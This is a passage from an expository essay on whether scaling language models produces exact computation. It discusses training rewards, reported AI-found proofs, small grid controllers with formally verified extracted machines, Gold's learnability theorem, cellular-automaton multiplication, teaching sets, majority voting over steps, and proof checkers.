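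Partial credit was essential here, so the dispute over scores also matters for training. Exact match may be the right way to judge the final program, but during training a smoother score can distinguish failures that are closer to success. The researchers changed the reward as well as adding compute, which limits what DELTA shows about scaling.

Whether a model has "no measurable chance" of success depends on the number of attempts. A model that samples from tokens with nonzero probabilities could eventually produce any answer. By the rule of three, a model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 1%. ProRL and DELTA are more convincing than a single new success would be, because the trained models went from no observed successes to frequent ones.

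Whether the original model could have found the answer in 256 attempts matters less for exact learning. A model that adds correctly 5% of the time has not learned addition, and extra attempts don't help a user who cannot recognize the right answer. Raising the success rate from 5% to almost 100% on every input would be a large step toward exactness, even if the model learned no new method. Yue's results also suggest that training that raises the average success rate could lower the chance of a right answer on some inputs.

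### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The most impressive recent evidence of new abilities comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, beating the standard approximations even slightly is as hard as solving some of the most difficult problems in computer science. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

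Earlier models had no measurable chance of solving these problems, and mathematicians had failed to solve them for decades. A small improvement in partial credit cannot explain the solutions, since nearly correct proofs would have left both questions open. The solutions also count against the view that language models can succeed only close to their training examples. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

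It is much harder to tell how much of this came from scaling. The companies have made their models larger and trained them on more data, but they have also added reinforcement learning, long written reasoning, repeated attempts and teams of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), for example, describes how Anthropic produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with dozens of agents working for 11 days under one researcher. The theorem already had a human proof, but the case shows how much such work can differ from asking one model one question.

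Repeated attempts matter especially for proofs, because a proof checker can reject the failures. If a system has a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof on each attempt, 3,000 independent attempts will find at least one about 95% of the time. The public then sees only the correct proof, and can't tell from it whether the lab improved the model, made more attempts, or both.

A system has to succeed only once to prove the Riemann hypothesis, whereas learning addition exactly requires a right answer for every pair of numbers. A system could therefore find the proof and still make mistakes on long sums without tools. To measure how size affects either ability, researchers would have to train several sizes of one model in the same way, give each the same number of attempts and the same tools, and compare which problems they solve.

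## Reaching exactness by means other than size

Some networks with a few hundred or a few thousand parameters calculate correctly with numbers hundreds of times longer than any in their training data. Other systems get exact results from language models that make mistakes. In both cases, researchers add something that scaling alone does not provide, such as a record of each step in a calculation or a program that checks the answer.

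### A controller on a grid

Papazov and colleagues trained small networks to calculate somewhat as a person does on squared paper. At each step, the network, which they call a controller, reads the symbol in a single cell of an unlimited grid, writes a symbol in its place, and then moves to a neighboring cell or stops. The problem is written on the grid at the start, and the answer is whatever the grid contains when the controller stops.

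The controller's own memory is a short list of numbers, $h$. When it reads a symbol $x$, it calculates three lists from this memory:

$$h_{\text{new}} = A_x h, \qquad \text{writing scores} = B_x h, \qquad \text{move scores} = C_x h$$

Each symbol has its own trained tables $A$, $B$ and $C$. Table $A$ updates the memory. Tables $B$ and $C$ score every symbol the controller could write and every move it could make, and the controller chooses the highest-scoring symbol and move. For binary addition, the memory holds 11 numbers and the controller has 891 parameters.

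The training data come from an expert, a program the researchers wrote by hand. For each step, the controller receives the symbol the expert read, the symbol it wrote and the move it made, but not the expert's internal state. To add two numbers, the expert reads the last digit of the second number, erases it, moves left across blank cells and adds that digit to the matching digit of the first number. The blank cells don't show which digit the expert erased, so the controller has to learn to remember it.

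The expert handles a longer carry by repeating the same step more times, so it needs no extra mechanism. In the binary sum 111 + 1, it adds 1 to the last digit, writes 0 and moves left with a carry. It turns the next two ones into zeros in the same way, then reaches a blank cell and writes 1, which gives 1000.

The controllers trained on 25 traces for binary addition and 250 for decimal addition, with numbers of at most three digits. For multiplication they trained on 100 binary and 10,000 decimal traces, with numbers of at most five digits. The best runs matched the expert at every step in the longest tests, which used 5,000-digit numbers for addition and 1,000-digit numbers for multiplication. They also passed the repeated-digit tests at those lengths. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers that are all nines takes about 50 million steps. By the horizon formula, a system that slipped at random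 would need to slip less than once in 72 million steps to have an even chance of finishing.

Training did not always succeed. Across nine training schedules for each task, five controllers passed the repeated-digit test at full length for decimal addition, three for binary multiplication and two for decimal multiplication. For binary addition, a memory of 5 numbers was too small, but memories of 8, 11, 14 and 17 numbers all worked. Two standard kinds of recurrent network also reached the test limits on the binary tasks, so the result does not depend on one design.

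Another controller learned to run programs. The researchers wrote the rules of a simple Turing machine on the grid beside its input, and trained a controller with 4,335 parameters on 75 traces from five such machines, using inputs of at most five symbols. The controller then ran those five machines and five new ones without error in tests with 500 symbols. The grid, which serves as memory, can grow while the parameters stay the same, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that one cannot enlarge a network's memory without changing its computation.

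### What the proofs cover

These tests cover only a few problems at each length. To get a stronger result, the researchers ran each trained controller on sample problems and recorded its memory at every step. They grouped similar memory values into states and noted which state followed each symbol. The resulting finite machines had 22 states for binary addition and 182 for decimal multiplication. The experts have 11 and 108, so the trained controllers organized the work differently.

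Papazov and colleagues proved that the extracted machines take the same steps as the expert on all valid inputs of any length. For binary addition, the proof divides the expert's work into 27 phases and matches them with states of the machine. It then checks 50 cases to confirm that both write the same symbol, make the same move and continue in matching phases. Induction extends this to any number of steps. The language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, the researchers checked them, and a program verifies the finite cases.

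They gave eight such proofs, covering binary and decimal arithmetic and the controller that runs programs. For the controller, the extracted machine provably simulates every Turing machine that uses binary symbols, on every nonempty binary input.

The proofs apply to the original networks only under a further assumption. For most of the controllers, this is that no further run would add a state or a transition to the extracted machine. The evidence for this is stronger for some controllers than for others. The machine for binary addition stopped changing after 4 of 100 sample runs, but the one for decimal multiplication stopped changing only after 1,870 of 2,000.

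In a second version, the tables contain probabilities, and choosing the most probable option in each column gives a finite machine directly. This version assumes that the network's memory stays within a fixed distance of the state it should represent, however long the run. It was harder to train and could not fit even small sets of decimal problems. Someone who needs a guarantee can avoid both assumptions by using the extracted machine instead of the network, which makes training a way to find an exact program.

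An earlier design was provably exact but needed more detailed supervision. In 2015, Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas introduced Neural Programmer-Interpreters, in which a recurrent network chooses from a library of named subprograms. Its training traces show when each subprogram starts, which others it calls and when it returns. In 2017, Cai, Shin and Song added recursion, so that a subprogram for addition can handle one column and then call itself for the rest. Each call starts with a fresh memory and faces only a limited number of situations. The researchers trained the network on 200 traces with numbers of at most three digits, then proved that it was right on every addition problem by checking all of these situations. The newer controllers do not need the names and boundaries of subprograms, and their proofs also cover multiplication.

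### Gold's theorem

Papazov and colleagues justify their use of traces partly with a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold. Gold considered a learner that receives an endless series of input-output pairs from an unknown function and guesses a program for the function after each pair. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always gives the same correct program, although it need not know when it has reached that point. Gold called this identification in the limit. He proved that no single algorithm can succeed for every computable function, even among functions that have an output for every input.

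The proof constructs a function that defeats any given learner:

1. Give the learner the output 0 for one input after another. A function that continues with zeros forever is computable, so a successful learner must eventually guess a program that predicts 0 for the next input.
2. At that point, make the next output 1, so that the guess is wrong.
3. Go back to the first step.

A computer can carry out this construction by simulating the learner, so the resulting function is computable. The computer has to test several guesses in parallel because some of the guessed programs may never finish. The learner guesses wrong infinitely often, so it never settles on a correct program.

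A natural strategy would be to go through a list of all such functions and always guess the first one that fits the data. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, a survey of this field, explain why no program can produce the list. If it contained $f_0, f_1, f_2$ and so on, one could define

$$g(x) = f_x(x) + 1$$

This function is computable, but it differs from each function $f_n$ on the list at input $n$.

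The theorem is a weaker argument for traces than it first appears. In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) prove that inputs and outputs are enough if the learner knows what kind of limit there is on running time. For example, a learner can identify any function computable in polynomial time, including addition and multiplication, because it can reject candidate programs that run for too long. In their later paper with D'Angelo, they acknowledge that Gold's theorem does not prevent a learner from finding a particular arithmetic algorithm.

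Papazov and Flammarion show that a rough upper limit on the number of steps in each example is enough to get around the theorem for harder functions too, without full traces. But their method tries Turing machines in order of size, and the number of machines grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. In practice, traces make the search much easier. They come with no general guarantee, though, because the same researchers prove that some controllers cannot be learned from traces whose number and length grow only as a power of the number of states.

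### Multiplication with a local rule

The multiplication network that Wei describes has only 321 parameters and gets a different kind of help. It is a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell repeatedly updates itself according to the same rule and the values of its neighbors. To multiply two binary numbers with digits $a_i$ and $b_j$, counted from the right and starting at 0, Wei fills the grid with their products:

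$$G_{i,j} = a_i\,b_j$$

The remaining work is to add these products in the right places. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left. This brings products that belong to the same digit of the answer into the same cell of the first column. The cells in that column also pass on carries:

$$G'_{i,0} = (G_{i,0} \bmod 2) + \lfloor G_{i-1,0}/2 \rfloor + G_{i-1,1}$$

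The three terms are what stays in the cell, the carry from the cell above, and the value from the second column. The table shows the first column for 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary.

| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row contains one eight and one one, which makes 9.

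The network has to learn this update from a three-by-three block of cells. For training, Wei takes numbers of two to six bits, runs the correct rule for a random number of steps and uses the next state of the grid as the target. The network therefore never has to infer a long calculation from its final answer. It also receives a signal showing whether each value is odd or even, which makes the carry rule easier to learn.

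After every update, the program rounds each cell to the nearest whole number and replaces negative values with zero. Rounding removes any error smaller than one half before the next step. Without it, small errors could build up over the 4,106 steps of the longest test, much as Raju and Netrapalli think they do in language models.

The network was right on every tested pair up to 4,096 bits, about 683 times the longest training length. Wei tested 200 random pairs at each length up to 16 bits and 50 at each longer length. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 50 pairs is consistent with an error rate of about 6%.

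It should be possible to check the network much more strongly by testing it on every possible block of nine cells. Under the correct rule, no cell ever holds a value above 3, and cells beyond the edge always count as −1, so a block has fewer than two million possible contents. If the rounded output were right for all of them, the network would be right for numbers of any length. A similar check is not available for a transformer, because each output can depend on the whole text.

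Size had some effect here too. Three of ten seeds succeeded with 81 parameters, nine with 161, and all ten with 321.

Wei gave a transformer with 6,625 parameters the same grid, training method and rounding. It learned to predict single steps perfectly, but its accuracy fell to zero when it applied its rule repeatedly to larger grids. Adding position encodings did not help. Wei attributes the failure to attention dividing its weight among all the cells, so that a pattern learned on a small grid changes on a larger one. The automaton always uses nine cells, whatever the size of the grid.

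This comparison shows that the layout alone was not enough. It is weaker evidence about scale, because all the transformers Wei tested on this task were tiny. The automaton is simple but needs a lot of computation. It updates about $n^2$ cells at each of about $n$ steps, so multiplying numbers twice as long takes about eight times the work.

### Examples that a teacher chooses

Traces and intermediate states show the learner how to do a task. A teacher who shows only answers can still help by choosing good examples. Suppose the rule is to accept whole numbers of at least 50, and the learner places its boundary halfway between the largest rejected number and the smallest accepted one it has seen. With 49 and 50 as examples, it places the boundary at 49.5 and classifies every whole number correctly. With 31 and 72, it places the boundary at 51.5 and wrongly rejects 50 and 51.

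A maximum-margin classifier does the same with many inputs. It chooses the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on a finite set of inputs with $d$ components, at most $2d+2$ well-chosen examples make this classifier match the rule exactly.

The proof starts from the learner's answer when it has seen every possible input. The direction of its boundary, $w$, is a weighted sum of differences between accepted and rejected points that lie closest to the boundary:

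$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(x_i^{+} - x_i^{-}), \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

A standard theorem of geometry shows that $d+1$ of these differences are enough. Each involves two points, so $2d+2$ points fix the same boundary.

For comparing two 20-bit integers, $d$ is 40, so 82 chosen examples are enough, whereas at least about half a million random ones are needed. For 64-bit integers, 258 chosen examples are enough, but the number of random ones needed is far too large to be practical.

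The choice of teaching set depends on the learner as well as the rule. György and colleagues expect that an ordinary neural network would do badly on the same small set. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be too hard to calculate. In their simulations, even a linear classifier given a good set took very long to reach the exact rule with ordinary gradient training. For networks, teaching sets are so far mostly a starting point for further work. Papazov and colleagues have designed sets that make the expert use all its transitions, but have not yet tested them in training.

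A teacher can also respond to mistakes. In Dana Angluin's 1988 model of learning, the learner proposes a rule and the teacher replies with an example on which the rule fails. Developers who add training data wherever a language model fails do something similar, but they have no teacher who is certain to find the next failure.

### Running code

An inexact network can sometimes produce exact results. For example, a language model can write a short program for a sum, and the computer that runs it handles every carry correctly. The model still has to choose the right operation, copy the numbers into the program and report the result. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors when it copied the result or did not use its code.

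Translation is harder when the problem is in ordinary language. György and colleagues cite Goedel-Prover, a 2025 system that translated mathematical problems into a formal language. Its translations were correct 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on others. Newer models may well do better, but the computer cannot check whether a valid formal problem is the one the user meant.

### Voting on small steps

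Another approach is to ask a model the same small question several times and choose the answer by vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered one move and included the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. The system threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and accepted an answer once it was a set number of votes ahead of the others.

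Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, all wrong votes agree with each other, and votes are independent. If the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The table applies this to 1,048,575 moves with a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required | Wrong moves after voting | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
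|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |

Reaching a lead of four takes only slightly more than four votes per move on average. When errors are independent, voting extends the horizon with very few extra votes. The error rate never reaches zero, but the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

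Voting cannot correct a mistake that the model usually makes. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes, one wrong answer gets 60%, and voting stops when either leads by four, the right answer wins only about 16% of the time. Averaging several Neural GPUs did not help with long carries for the same reason. Voting also does not check the strategy or the division into steps, both of which the researchers supplied. Many real tasks have no known division into a million easy questions.

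### Proof checkers

A proof checker avoids the problem of shared mistakes. It is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A model can produce any number of bad proofs without doing harm, because the checker rejects them.

György and colleagues give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs. If a problem is already in a formal language, poor training can slow the search but cannot make the system produce a wrong answer.

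Proof checkers can also verify software, but writing the proofs takes people a long time. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. A language model could in principle write such proofs much faster.

Suppose a model proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof covers every input in that range, including rare ones that random testing could miss.

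The guarantee covers only the statement that the model proved. In this example, it does not cover larger inputs or whether the program calculates the right answers. A badly chosen statement can also be true but useless. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement that its output be in order. Someone has to check that the formal statement expresses what users need, and trust the checker and the hardware.

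Such proofs verify the software, but the model that wrote them can remain unreliable. That is enough for many purposes, because a user who needs correct software does not care how many failed proofs came first. This approach does not help when the model answers a question directly, without a program or proof to check.

### Whether demonstrations give the algorithm away

A skeptic could say that these small networks succeed because researchers gave them the algorithm. This objection is strongest for the multiplication automaton. The grid already contains every product of two digits, the training targets come from the correct rule, and the network only has to fit a function of nine small numbers. The grid controller has to learn what to store, but its traces also come from a finished program for the same task, so neither method would help with a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

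Papazov and colleagues reply that people also learn procedures by watching others. Pupils see a teacher's chalk move across the blackboard, but not the teacher's thoughts. Few children would work out long multiplication from a list of products, so it seems unfair to require a network to do so before accepting that it has learned the rule. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the traces are much more detailed than a lesson. They record every movement from one cell to the next, including thousands of steps across blank cells in a long problem.

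Demonstrations alone are also not enough. Papazov and colleagues describe work by Hou and colleagues, who trained transformers on traces that included the internal states of a Turing machine. These traces revealed more than the grid controllers' traces did. The transformers trained on products of a 50-digit number and a one- or three-digit number, and reached 97% accuracy when the longer number had 100 digits. Dziri and colleagues likewise found that training GPT-3 on written steps did not make its multiplication generalize to larger problems. Besides demonstrations, the grid controllers had the advantage that each decision depended on one visible symbol and a small memory. The rest of the calculation also stayed on the grid, where its length could not affect the controller.

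An advocate of scaling can answer the skeptic differently. A large language model can often write the algorithm, as Lawsen's test with the Tower of Hanoi showed, so a person does not have to supply it. The model could then run its program or use it to produce traces for a small controller. This would work for any task the model can program correctly, and a proof checker could confirm that the program meets a formal statement of the task. A person would still have to check that the statement describes the intended task.
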